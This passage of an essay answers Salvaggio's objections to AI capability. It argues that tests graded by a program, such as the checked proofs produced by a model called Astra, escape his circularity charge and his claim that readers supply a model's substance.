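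Salvaggio also calls the reasoning circular, because engineers design language models to produce the signs of thought that the tests look for. This is a serious objection to tests in which a model has to impress a human judge. It has much less force when success doesn't depend on a person's impression, and Salvaggio himself says that code either runs or doesn't. He would call a model functional for coding but not intelligent, and he thinks code is very different from writing about police brutality, where the words should convey what somebody has been through.

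So far Salvaggio has denied thought and experience, not ability. But he also writes that language models "do not understand a problem and cannot offer advice", and that their powers lie in language and in the reader's interpretation. The claim about advice could be a claim about ability. If it means that no model's advice helps anyone solve a problem, people can test it by following the advice. Astra's two proofs are also evidence against the idea that the reader supplies the substance, because the prompt contained the problem but no solution, and a program checked the proofs without relying on a reader's interpretation.
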